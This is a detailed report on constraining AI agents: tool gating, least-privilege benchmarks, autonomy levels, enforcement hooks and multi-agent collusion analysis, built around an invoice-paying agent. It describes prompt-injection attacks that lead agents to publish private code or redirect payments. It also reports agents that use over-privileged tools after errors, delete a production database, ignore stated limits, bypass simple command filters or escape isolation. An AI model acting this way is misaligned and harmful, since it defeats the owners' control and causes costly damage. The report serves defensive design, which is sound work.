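Somebody first writes a contract for each tool. It states which facts the tool needs, which facts it produces, what it costs to use, and whether its risk is low, medium or high. For a tool above low risk, it also names the facts that authorise its use, such as a confirmed recipient for sending mail. The system then looks for the sequence of tools that leads from the known facts to the goal with the lowest score:

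score = Σ cost + λ × Σ risk,

where low risk counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 4, and the operator chooses λ. Suppose one route takes a single high-risk step and another takes three low-risk steps, each at a cost of 1. Their scores are 1 + 4λ and 3, so the system prefers the longer route whenever λ is above 0.5.

The system shows the agent only the tools on the chosen route that it can use next, and hides any tool if the facts needed to authorise its use are missing. If no tools remain, the system shows one that can establish a missing fact, such as a tool that asks the user to confirm a payment. If no trusted tool can do so, the system stops and requests help.

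Iyer and Babu built their own benchmark, RiskGate, with 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks attractive before the agent is authorised to use it, and each of these tasks has three versions of a planted instruction. The test agent was a simple program that obeyed a planted instruction whenever it could see the necessary tool. With all tools visible, every attack succeeded. With a filter that showed only the next useful tools, without considering risk, 25% of attacks succeeded. With causal gating, no attack succeeded and the agent still completed every task. When seven language models replaced the simple program, the success rates for attacks were again 25% with the filter and zero with gating. Gating used about 17% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per task.

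Gating somewhat reduced task success when λ was too low. At λ = 0.5, the agent completed only 89% of tasks because the search selected dangerous shortcuts that the system then withheld.

The zero is almost true by definition, because the attacks called for tools that the method had hidden. The 25% reflects the benchmark's design, in which 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. Iyer and Babu acknowledge this and say the most important gap is the lack of testing on an independent benchmark. Their most informative result may be that 25% of attacks succeeded again when they let planted text forge the authorising facts. If the invoice agent's payment tool appears once an order "has been matched", a program working from company records has to record the match, because a model reading the supplier's mail could record a false one.

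Gating also doesn't check how the agent uses a visible tool. An agent allowed to reply to a supplier could send the reply to someone else. A checker such as Progent could block the wrong address, so the two methods would work well together. The contracts are a harder problem, because a company that can state everything each tool needs and produces may be able to write a fixed workflow instead of building an agent.

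The security results of these systems can't be ranked, because each comes from a different test. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the field has no agreed criteria, and recommends measuring wrongly blocked calls, the burden on users and added delay, as well as attacks prevented.

### Choosing a stronger tool than the step needs

An agent often has several permitted tools that could do the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested which of them agents choose. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are standard, and three are "risk" tools that have more authority, affect more data, bypass a safeguard or make a more lasting change. Two language models checked that every tool could complete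 its task, and human experts then reviewed the scenarios.

In one scenario, the agent has to assign an employee to a different manager. The standard tools go through the personnel system, with its checks and notifications. One risk tool writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to update every company directory at once.

The agent has up to five turns, and standard tools may at first return a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The benchmark counts it as a violation when an agent uses a risk tool before trying all three standard tools. Six of 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

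Errors prompted many of the violations. GPT-5.2 chose a risk tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in another 13, and after trying two in 35. In a later test, two small Qwen models committed violations in 6–8% of scenarios when no tool failed and in 57–63% when each standard tool failed on first use. The headline figures therefore come from agents facing tool failures, so a company whose tools rarely fail should see lower rates. PocketOS's agent also met an error, a credential that didn't match, before it looked for a more powerful one.

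General safety training didn't stop models from choosing more privilege than a task needed. One such method reduced a Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7% while its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The model had learned to refuse harmful requests, but it could still use too much privilege on a harmless one, such as assigning an employee to a different manager. Training aimed at privilege worked better. It cut Qwen3-8B's over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.0% of scenarios, with almost no loss on general tests.

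### Putting a price on permissions

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes telling the agent how much of its budget each permission uses, so that it can take privilege into account when it plans. The agent permanently holds a small set of permissions. It can borrow others within limits set by its owner, and each loan draws on the budget, which refills over time. A separate program, the issuer, grants and ends the loans.

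The organisation also sets a ceiling, a list of combinations of permissions that no agent may have. One rule, which the paper takes from Meta, forbids a session from having all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to make changes or send data out. The issuer still counts sensitive data towards this rule after the permission to read it has expired, because the text remains in the model's input.

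The cost per minute of everything an agent has borrowed is

cost = s × Σ (h × w).

Here w is the weight of each permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering). The factor h starts at 1 and grows if the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of Meta's three properties s is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the issuer refuses the third. More powerful permissions also expire sooner, because a loan lasts at most 60/w minutes, which is an hour for reading and 20 minutes for writing.

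The paper applies this to the GitHub assistant as it repairs a failing build in a public repository. The agent first borrows permission to read the code, which uses 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it has found the fault and borrows permission to write as well, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute. It returns both permissions six minutes later. The repair uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

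In a second task, the agent is supposed to summarise issues but reads a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. It gets temporary access to one private repository after another until it has eight and too little budget left for a ninth. The owner then receives a single request for access to 22 private repositories. The budget runs out about 18 minutes after the agent first gained access, and the issuer withdraws all eight permissions. The ceiling matters more, because it blocks the agent's attempts to publish anything, however much budget remains.

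These figures come from a short simulation with values chosen for illustration. The paper reports no tests with real agents, so it gives no measurements of security or lost task success. Its guarantees also assume that the agent can act only through the issuer, which the paper calls its most demanding assumption. PocketOS's agent would have bypassed the scheme by finding a token that no issuer was tracking.

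Three of the proposal's authors helped to test its central idea. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran ToolPrivBench on eight models, with and without a label on each tool that gave its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried a written instruction to use the least privilege and to retry failed tools before using stronger ones. Nothing enforced either. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, were as follows:

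| What the model received | Used a risk tool before trying all standard tools | Used a risk tool at any point | Completed the task without a risk tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the violations that the benchmark counts, but mostly by delaying them. The agent tried each standard tool once, received three temporary errors, and then used a risk tool, even though every standard tool would have worked on a second attempt. The benchmark's usual measure doesn't count these delayed cases, so it understates how often agents use more power than they need under these conditions.

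The content of the labels mattered, because labels with response times instead of costs did not reduce violations on any of the eight models. The accuracy of the costs mattered less, since two small models kept most of the benefit when 30% of the costs were wrong.

Models that made safer choices sometimes finished fewer tasks. With both labels and instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 90.4% of tasks by any means, down from 96.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a risk tool, but without any help it completed 19.9% of tasks, because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping this way counts as failure on the benchmark, though a company might well prefer it to an agent directly changing the employee database.

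Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are an easy addition to enforcement but can't replace it. Their figures support this, since even the best combination left Qwen3.5-397B using a risk tool in 39.3% of scenarios. If a task never needs the master credentials, the company should remove the tool that uses them. Labels and instructions are more useful where the agent sometimes has a good reason to use the stronger tool.

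### Official and industry guidance

The 2026 Singapore Consensus also calls for an agent's scope to change as the task evolves, and it requires fresh authorisation at certain points. Progent's policy changes and the elastic proposal's expiring loans are two ways to do this. Both are research designs, and a company that wanted to follow the Consensus fully would have to do much of the engineering itself.

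Microsoft (2026) warns that organisations are expanding what agents do faster than they are adapting their identity and authorisation systems. It says an agent without a managed identity and role-based permissions may read or change sensitive data it was not meant to reach. One wrong permission may also do more damage than with an ordinary automated account, because an agent can work across several systems in a single task. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity and a specific scope.

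A company can't narrow an agent's permissions if the agent logs in as the head of accounts, so the agent first needs its own identity. But the permissions of a role are still broader than a single task needs. The role of invoice agent would include permission to pay any registered supplier, even while the agent is reading an invoice from just one of them.

The AWS scoping matrix has a similar limit. It assigns a whole system to one of four scopes, which helps a company choose safeguards for the invoice agent but not decide what the agent needs for a particular invoice. For that decision, it is more useful that AWS classifies every action in its cloud service as listing, reading, tagging, writing or managing permissions. A company could use these classes as a starting point for the risk levels and weights that causal gating and elastic least privilege require.

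The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, comes closer to matching an agent's access to its current task. Xu reports that the protocol recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when needed. This recommendation doesn't settle who should approve a request or how the system should recognise an unreasonable one.

### Agents that use a screen

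All these methods arguably assume an agent with neatly defined tools. An agent that operates a web browser or a whole computer has only a few, such as clicking, typing and scrolling, and it needs all of them for almost any task. Progent could restrict where the agent clicks on the screen, but the rule would be meaningless as soon as a page changed its layout. Causal gating would have to assign every click the same risk level. Coding agents that can type any command have much the same problem.

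A company can restrict the agent at other points, although the objection is right about where these systems put their checks. When an agent clicks "pay", the browser sends a request to the bank, which checks whether the logged-in account may make payments. If the company gives the agent an account that can prepare payments but not release them, the bank will refuse to release a payment whatever the agent clicks.

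The company can also run the browser in a sandbox that connects only to the bank, the portal and the order system. A planted instruction to upload invoices to an unknown website would then fail, whatever the agent clicked. A program between the browser and the internet could also inspect the browser's requests, which often have a definite address and set of values even when the clicks don't. Somebody would have to work out which requests each website uses, and do it again when the website changed. Estimating what a task needs is also difficult. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites research on sandboxing browser agents to support the point that the estimate can be too narrow or too broad.

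These measures fail when a website offers only one kind of account. An agent using an employee's logged-in browser can then do everything the employee can do there, including things no issuer gave it permission to do, and no issuer will withdraw that access. The company would do better to give the agent a tool limited to the few operations it needs, if the website provides an interface for one. Otherwise, the company can't limit the agent's permissions to those the task needs, and has to rely on restricting what the agent may do there without human involvement.

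## Limiting what an agent may decide without a person

Once a company has narrowed an agent's permissions as far as it can, it has to choose which decisions the agent may make alone. It can settle some before the agent reads any outside text and leave others to a person. For the rest, it can set limits, such as a maximum amount or a point at which the agent must stop.

### Fixing the steps in advance

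In an ordinary agent, the model chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, so a supplier's email can influence everything the agent does afterwards. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while they rely on current language models. They propose six narrower design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

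| Pattern | What the design fixes | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of several ready-made actions and never sees the results | Trigger a listed action, if the text is in the request itself |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change values in those calls, such as the body of a mail |
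| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for that one document |
| Dual model | One model plans and calls tools but never sees outside text, and a second model reads the text but has no tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and has models without tools interpret outside text | Change values inside the program |
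| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss. Under plan-then-execute, the model plans two calls before it opens the calendar, one to read today's entries and one to email them to her boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call, but it can change what the email says.

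CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern. A model writes a program from the user's request alone, and the program then runs on the outside data. CaMeL also tracks where values come from, so that a policy can refuse to use, for example, an address taken from a stranger's mail. A program of this kind for the invoice agent might have five steps:

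1. Get the message from the mailbox.
2. Have a model without tools find the order number in it.
3. Look up that order in the company's records.
4. If the company has received all the goods and hasn't yet paid, pay the order's amount to the account on file.
5. Otherwise, pass the invoice to a clerk.

A hostile invoice could at most cause a payment to a real supplier for goods that the company has received. But the steps for processing an invoice are the same every time, so a programmer could write them once as an ordinary workflow. Having a model write the program is more useful for an assistant whose user asks for something different each time.

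A fixed plan can still contain choices. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes an agent whose user wants a meeting at 10:00, or at 16:00 if the first time is taken. The calendar's contents determine which time the agent books, and the agent is authorised to create only one meeting. An instruction to delete mail, planted in the same calendar, has no effect because the agent is not authorised to use any mail tool. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) similarly lets outside data select among the branches already in a web agent's program, but not add operations, branches or tasks.

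That design requires a list of a website's operations, which the program calls instead of clicking. The list alone doesn't protect the agent. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads comments in a code repository and then picks its next call. A hostile comment could direct it to the operation that deletes the repository, if its credentials allow that. To prevent this, the program has to be complete before any comments are read.

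An agent's steps can't always be fixed in advance. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* separates tasks whose steps a program can fix beforehand, with or without a model to interpret text along the way, from tasks that need replanning, which the design can't support. Tasks that need replanning include those that best justify an agent, such as following up a credit note for goods returned from a different order. A company would have to give such a task to a clerk or accept an agent that chooses its own steps.

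Even a fixed sequence of commands can do harm if an attacker controls the values passed to them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that commits to using only two commands, to find files and to move them. A planted instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

### What a fixed plan costs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that a mail and calendar assistant would lose little from planning first, because its sequence of actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. An agent that answers questions from a database would lose more, since it could no longer check whether the results answer the question. They reason about these losses but don't measure them.

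*SPA* (2026) describes an agent that plans before it acts and tests it on the AgentDojo benchmark. In its most successful configuration, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks, and attacks succeeded in four runs, all in banking. When the researchers added information-flow checks, which block untrusted data from reaching sensitive tools, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of tasks. About 53% of runs ended because a check blocked a step, typically one that passed outside text to a tool that required trusted values. In another configuration, the planner wrote abstract steps for the system to match to real tools later. The matching often failed, and the agent completed no travel tasks.

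The checks account for the drop from 53.0% to 29.0%. The fixed plan has a separate drawback, since about 19% of runs never started carrying out a plan even without the checks.

An invoice agent that paid whatever amount the supplier wrote would fail the same kind of check every time, which is another reason to take the amount from company records. A system can also send a refused call to a person instead of ending the task, as the agents Kolluri and colleagues tested did. The protection can therefore leave some tasks unfinished and take up staff time.

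*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends that in high-risk fields such as finance, an expert approve the plan before the agent carries out any of it, because a person who checks each step of a bad plan can still get a bad result. The paper also warns that even experts may approve a flawed plan because the agent presents it confidently. The invoice agent needs few approvals, because one approved program can handle every regular invoice. But approving the program doesn't cover the amount and payee on each invoice, so the company still needs limits on how much the program may pay and to whom.

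### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that a developer can apply without writing a plan. Within a session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three abilities: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. The elastic proposal's forbidden combination comes from this rule.

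An agent that needs all three properties requires human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The reasoning is that an attacker who wants to steal data has to get an instruction into the agent, reach the data and send it out, so removing any one of the properties stops the attack.

The invoice agent has all three. It reads suppliers' mail (A), can see past invoices and orders (B), and can send mail and make payments (C). The company can't realistically remove A by accepting mail only from trustworthy senders, because an attacker may have taken over a real supplier's account. It could remove B by having the agent read each invoice without access to anything else and return an order number to a script, or remove C by having the agent propose payments for a clerk to release.

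Meta also allows an agent to change properties within a session if the change breaks the chain. For example, an agent could search the internet first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. Similarly, the invoice agent could lose its mail and payment tools as soon as it reads an invoice, then search the orders and propose a payment.

Whether the agent may make small payments alone depends on what counts as reliable validation. A program that checks every payment against the company's records arguably qualifies, but a list of permitted mail recipients is less convincing. In one of Meta's examples, an agent with A and B may send mail without approval to trusted recipients. Registered suppliers shouldn't count as trusted, because a dishonest one could hide an instruction in its invoice and have the agent mail it a competitor's prices. A mail tool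 that can send only standard questions would prevent this.

The rule doesn't prevent many kinds of harm, and Meta acknowledges most of them. It doesn't cover agents' own mistakes, excessive privileges, or false information in an agent's answers, and a person may confirm an action without reading the warning. In Crane's account, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database wasn't acting on hostile text. It had only B and C, access to sensitive systems and the ability to change them, so the rule would have let it work unsupervised. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent with B and C that changes production systems with as little human intervention as possible. Meta protects it by filtering what it reads, which doesn't prevent it from acting on a wrong guess.

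Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and similar principles. It is useful for finding dangerous combinations of properties, but it doesn't set limits on how much of each property to allow. For example, an agent that can pay €100 has property C, and so does one that can pay €1 million.

### A level for each kind of action

Zeltser (2026), in *Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes setting autonomy separately for each kind of action, so that an agent might read records alone while a person approves everything it deletes. He wrote the guide for security teams, but says other departments can use the same table, for instance for an agent that pays invoices. He divides actions into five classes:

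- Read means querying data.
- Write means making a change that the agent can undo in the same system without a saved copy.
- Send means communicating with anyone outside the team that runs the agent.
- Spend means committing money, credits or quota.
- Delete means removing something that people can recover only from a saved copy or by rebuilding it, if at all.

Each class gets one of five levels. At L0 a person does the work, and at L1 the agent recommends or drafts and a person acts. At L2 the agent acts after a person approves. At L3 it acts alone within set limits and a person handles the exceptions, and at L4 it acts alone and a person audits the results. Zeltser considers the step from L2 to L3 the biggest increase in authority, because the agent no longer needs approval for each action.

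Write and Delete are the hardest classes to tell apart. If an agent cuts a computer off from the network, the agent can reconnect the computer with the same program, so the action is a Write. If the agent quarantines a file, the file can be restored only from a stored copy, which the security software discards after some days, so the action is a Delete. Zeltser doesn't let a backup change the class, because the backup might be missing or out of date when someone needs it.

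A backup can still justify a higher level of autonomy. In Zeltser's example, an agent removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. A person should approve each deletion if it is permanent, but the agent can handle routine cases alone if it moves the messages to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them. Railway's 48-hour undo is a similar safeguard.

The invoice company could make payments easier to reverse by holding each one until the next morning. Zeltser's test is whether people can undo an action faster than the damage spreads, so the delay would help only if a clerk checked the waiting payments for fraud every morning before they went out.

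Zeltser has a stricter rule for agents that read untrusted text. Any class in which mistakes are expensive or hard to undo should be at L2 or below. If the agent needs a higher level, the organisation should tighten its limits on amounts, recipients or the systems it can change. Reading needs limits too, because a planted instruction can make an agent search data its task doesn't require.

### The invoice agent's limits

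With the €1,000 threshold and €15,000 daily cap from the earlier cost example, the company's settings might look like this:

| Kind of action | Level | Limits | The program stops the agent and calls a clerk if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | L3 | The current message and the same supplier's orders | No order matches |
| Send | L3 | One standard question per invoice, to the address on file | The agent requests a second message |
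| Spend, below €1,000 | L3 | 10 payments an hour, in office hours only, and €15,000 a day | The price differs, the order is closed, or the supplier's bank account changed in the past 30 days |
| Spend, €1,000 or more | L2 | A clerk approves each payment | The clerk refuses |
| Write and Delete | L0 | The agent has no tools for either | It requests such a tool |
| All actions together | | 15 tool calls per invoice, and 50 invoices between reviews | A tool fails twice |

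The program still takes the amount and bank account for every payment from company records, and the other payment limits are there in case that protection fails. Suppose a fault in the program let an attacker choose the account, and the agent began making payments of €900. The attacker would get €9,000 in the first hour and €5,400 in the second before the daily cap blocked the seventeenth payment. The hourly limit gives staff some time to notice, and the agent can make payments only during office hours, when staff are at work. In normal use, the agent makes five or six small payments an hour, so the hourly limit would seldom delay a payment to an honest supplier.

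The limit of 15 tool calls stops an agent that gets stuck. A regular invoice takes three calls, one to read the message, one to find the order and one to pay. The agent also stops when a tool fails twice, because in the ToolPrivBench tests errors often led agents to use a more powerful tool.

An ordinary program can check every stop condition in the table. "Stop if you are unsure" would be a poor condition because an agent that confidently misread an invoice wouldn't stop. None of the conditions in the table catches an agent that wrongly dismisses an invoice as a duplicate. Zeltser's five classes don't cover this case either, because they classify actions and the agent takes none. The program can catch this error by listing, at the end of each day, every invoice that the agent has neither paid nor passed to a clerk.

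The clerk reviews the agent's work after every 50 invoices, or about once a day. The review should cover the totals, the unfinished invoices and a small sample of payments. If the clerk rechecked all 50 at three minutes each, the company would lose the time it had saved by letting the agent pay small amounts alone.

Zeltser also wants each row of an organisation's table to name an accountable person, describe the harm that could still happen, and list the events that should reopen the decision. In one of his sample workflows, which uses invented values, two false alarms in a quarter lower the agent's level. The invoice company would need a different threshold, because at the 0.5% error rate assumed earlier, the agent gets four or five of its 900 small payments wrong every month, and two errors in a quarter would be unusually few. If a clerk rechecks a random 90 of the 900 each month, the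 sample should contain about one error every two months. Three in one month would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, and would be a good reason to return small payments to L2.

Such a rule works only if somebody notices the errors, so Zeltser also gives every row an expiry date. On that date, every grant above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it based on the agent's recent record. The company's clerk would then have to approve all 1,000 monthly payments instead of 100, as well as every reading of a message. Zeltser intends this inconvenience to make the accountable person decide promptly. A change of model should also reopen the decision, because the record shows how the old model performed.

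He lets an agent gain autonomy with a good record and lose it with a bad one. But under the task-based reading of least agency, a faultless year at L3 does not justify removing the invoice agent's payment limits.

### Checks outside the model

An agent can break limits that are only written into its instructions, as Replit's agent did despite Lemkin's warnings. The company can enforce these limits with a check outside the model, such as Progent's, which can refuse to run a tool call.

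The check must cover what the agent has already done as well as whether its credential is valid. In Microsoft's example, using a Slack token to post a meeting summary is harmless, but the same action becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Similarly, a €900 payment is within the invoice agent's limits in the morning but not after it has paid out €14,400 that day.

Many agent frameworks provide hooks for such checks. A hook is a point at which the program running the agent pauses and calls another program. Google's *Agent hooks*, a page of developer documentation, includes a short script that runs before the agent executes a command. The script blocks any command containing "rm -rf", which deletes files and folders without confirmation, and allows everything else. This rule is simple to enforce but too narrow, since an agent can delete the same files with a different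 command. Progent's approach of blocking every call that no rule allows is safer.

According to Zeltser, few commercial products can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run without it. If neither the software nor a manual check can enforce the level of autonomy chosen for an action, he recommends lowering it to one that either can enforce.

### Two specifications with the same initials

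Each framework has its own kind of hook, so a company with several agents may have to write the same rule several times. Two projects, both abbreviated ACS, try to solve this.

The Agent Control Standard is an open specification for the messages between an agent and a separate checker, called a Guardian Agent. Its first public version appeared on 27 May 2026, according to *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), a post for Pillar Security, a founding contributor. Two Zenity employees were coordinating the work at launch, and OWASP announced on 1 September that it had received the standard as a donation.

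The standard has hooks throughout an agent's work, including when a session starts, a message arrives, or the agent calls a tool, reads or writes memory, or starts another agent. At each hook, the program running the agent sends the checker the details of the action, such as the tool, the values and the earlier steps. Fogel lists five possible responses: permit, deny, modify, ask and defer. If the invoice agent requested the €1,840 payment for printer parts, the checker would return "ask", and the program would wait for a clerk. The standard also covers logs of the agent's actions and an inventory of its models, tools and memory, updated as they change.

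Hooks on memory could stop a forged bank account from affecting later payments. In an example from OWASP's *Supported hooks*, which documents a similar specification called AOS, a payments agent is about to save a company's account number for future use. The checker can allow, block or change the note before the agent stores it.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is a separate project within the company's toolkit for governing agents. A developer writes a file that assigns rules to any of eight points in the agent's work, such as before a model call or after a tool call. Microsoft's software evaluates the rules and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. The same file works with agents written in different programming languages. Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* describes the specification as a public preview that may still change.

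The Agent Control Standard mainly defines how an agent's platform communicates with a checker, which any vendor can supply. Microsoft's specification defines the file of rules and comes with software to apply them. A vendor that advertises "ACS support" could mean either, and rules written for one may not work with the other.

With either project, the company still has to choose the €15,000 limit, express it as a rule, and supply the information the rule needs. Microsoft's software keeps no memory between checks, so the program running the agent must include the day's total each time it submits a payment for checking. If a developer forgets to include the total, the software can't apply the daily cap correctly.

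The quality of a check also depends on its implementation. The Agent Control Standard leaves this to each vendor, and a vendor might use a language model as the checker. That could help with questions of judgement, such as whether an email to a supplier serves the task, but a hostile invoice that misleads the agent might also mislead the checker. Comparing a payment with a cap is arithmetic, so the company should use ordinary code for it.

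### When limits don't hold

One objection to such limits is that a capable agent may get past them even if they seemed secure. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents it was testing in supposed isolation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the month before.

This is a good objection to any design that depends on a single barrier. A hook can check only the actions that pass through it, and an agent that can run its own commands or send its own web requests may be able to bypass it. The invoice agent is easier to contain because it has four fixed tools and cannot run other code. Even so, the company should test each limit before relying on it, for example by having the agent request a payment of €1,100 and confirming that no money moves without a clerk.

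The company should also put the most important limit in a system that the agent can't reach. It could open a separate bank account for small payments, without an overdraft, and have a clerk restore the balance each morning by transferring at most €15,000. Even if every check in the company's own software failed, the agent could pay out only what was in the account.

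## Limiting what several agents can do together

Most limits on the invoice agent depend on records that it can't change. It can pay only suppliers in the company's register, and only into the bank account on file. Suppose the company sets up another agent to maintain that register. The register agent reads suppliers' letters, approves new suppliers and updates their bank details. It can't make payments, and the invoice agent can't edit the register, so both have narrow permissions.

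Together, the two agents can pay anyone. An attacker posing as a real supplier writes to the register agent with a new bank account, which the agent records. When the supplier's next genuine invoice arrives, the invoice agent matches it to an order and pays the attacker. The payment passes every check because the supplier, order and amount are correct and the account matches the one on file. The company's rule against paying into an account that changed in the past 30 days would only delay the theft.

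### Why dividing the work may not help

Companies often divide work among several agents on purpose. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) traces the practice to accounting, where no single person should control an entire sensitive process. Microsoft's cloud adoption guidance, which the paper cites, gives an example from financial services in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them.

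The division protects a company only if the two parties judge independently. A dishonest clerk who wants to redirect a payment usually has to persuade a colleague to help. Jing also cites an industry warning that agents can defeat the rule by routing approvals through one another. The invoice agent makes this even easier, because it uses whatever account it finds in the register and never reviews the change.

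Attackers can look for such links. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of threats, describes attackers who study logs to learn which agents call payment tools, then take over a less privileged agent that can relay requests to one of those agents.

The company may not notice the theft in its logs either. The register agent's log shows an update after a supplier's letter, and the invoice agent's log shows a payment for a matched invoice. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a paper on agents in scientific computing, describes a similar leak in which one agent writes a file, another reads protected data and a third sends text to an approved model service. Someone reviewing each agent's log separately would miss the sequence.

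### Parisel's measure of distance

Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes using agents' permissions to find dangerous combinations before the agents run. In the paper, "autonomy" means everything an agent can do itself or might influence other agents to do, whether or not a person approves each action.

The theory arranges a company's resources in a tree. The root is the whole company, the branches are its divisions and departments, and the leaves are resources such as a database or a payment queue. The distance between two different resources is

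distance = s × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of their lowest common ancestor, the smallest unit that contains both, and s is a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. The root has depth 0. Two permissions on the same resource are at distance zero.

The sensitivity factor depends on a label that records, among other things, whether confidentiality, integrity or both are at stake. A resource also inherits the labels of the units above it, and the formula uses the higher of the two resources' factors.

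Parisel's example has a division called Operations, which contains Finance, Engineering and Compliance, and another called Corporate, which contains Legal. Most of its sensitive resources have a factor of 1.75, which gives these distances:

| Where the two resources are | Smallest unit containing both | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in Finance's Controls section | Controls, depth 3 | 1.75 × 1/128 | 0.014 |
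| Different sections of Finance | Finance, depth 2 | 1.75 × 1/32 | 0.055 |
| Finance and Engineering | Operations, depth 1 | 1.75 × 1/8 | 0.21875 |
| Operations and Corporate | The whole company, depth 0 | 1.75 × 1/2 | 0.875 |

Each step up the tree multiplies the distance by four, while sensitivity can at most double it. Two resources in different departments are therefore always further apart than two in the same department, regardless of sensitivity.

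### From permissions to influence

Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can message each other directly. Parisel treats direct messages as a two-way link even when one agent only gives orders, because the other agent's reply could contain a planted instruction.

Parisel then draws a graph with an arrow from one agent to another wherever a meeting could have serious consequences. For a shared resource, Parisel calculates the greatest distance between anything the writing agent can write and anything the reading agent can read. If this distance is at least θ, a threshold that the company chooses, an arrow goes from the writer to the reader. For agents that exchange messages, the calculation includes all the permissions of both.

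An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. This is a worst case because an arrow means only that one agent can influence another, not that it can command the other or that data has passed between them.

A system satisfies least autonomy, in Parisel's sense, if it meets three conditions:

- Bounded reach: no two permissions in any agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a budget set by the company.
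- Authorised influence: every arrow is on the company's list of permitted influences.
- No collusion witness: no two agents form one of the dangerous patterns that the theory defines.

"Collusion" here means any of three patterns, whether or not the agents intend it. In the first, an agent can unlock access for another agent and also influences that agent. In the second, an agent influences whoever approves its access. In the third, a chain of influence connects two areas the company wants to keep apart, such as production systems and regulated data. The company has to state which approvals unlock which resources and which areas to separate.

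The register agent unlocks and influences what the invoice agent does. It records a bank account, which lets the invoice agent pay into that account, and the invoice agent reads what it wrote.

### The verdicts in Parisel's example

In the example, θ is 0.21875, which is the distance between Finance and Engineering, and the budget is 0.5. Eight of the ten agents are in pairs that share a queue.

| Agents | Main permissions | Verdict |
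|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Writes audit evidence in Compliance and reads legal holds in Corporate | Exceeds the budget, at 0.875 |
| Rate writer and key reader | One writes a rate feed in Finance, and the other reads a signing key in Engineering | Both pass, with an authorised influence of 0.21875 |
| Package writer and build reader | One writes notes in Finance and an audit package in Corporate, and the other reads build records in Engineering | The writer exceeds the budget, at 0.875, and the reader doesn't |
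| Transfer writer and release reader | One writes wire transfers and signing authorisations, and the other reads the authorisations and the release list that they unlock | Collusion |
| Requester and decider | The requester writes the evidence that the decider reads before ruling on the requester's access to a release. The decider also reads a deployment policy in Engineering | Collusion |
| Bulletin reader | Reads one compliance bulletin | Passes |

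The system as a whole fails. In the two cases of collusion, all four agents involved are within the budget, so a reviewer who looked at each agent's reach separately would have approved them.

Parisel's example authorises all four arrows, names no areas to keep apart and includes no direct messages, so it doesn't test how the theory handles unauthorised influence, separated areas or agents that message each other directly.

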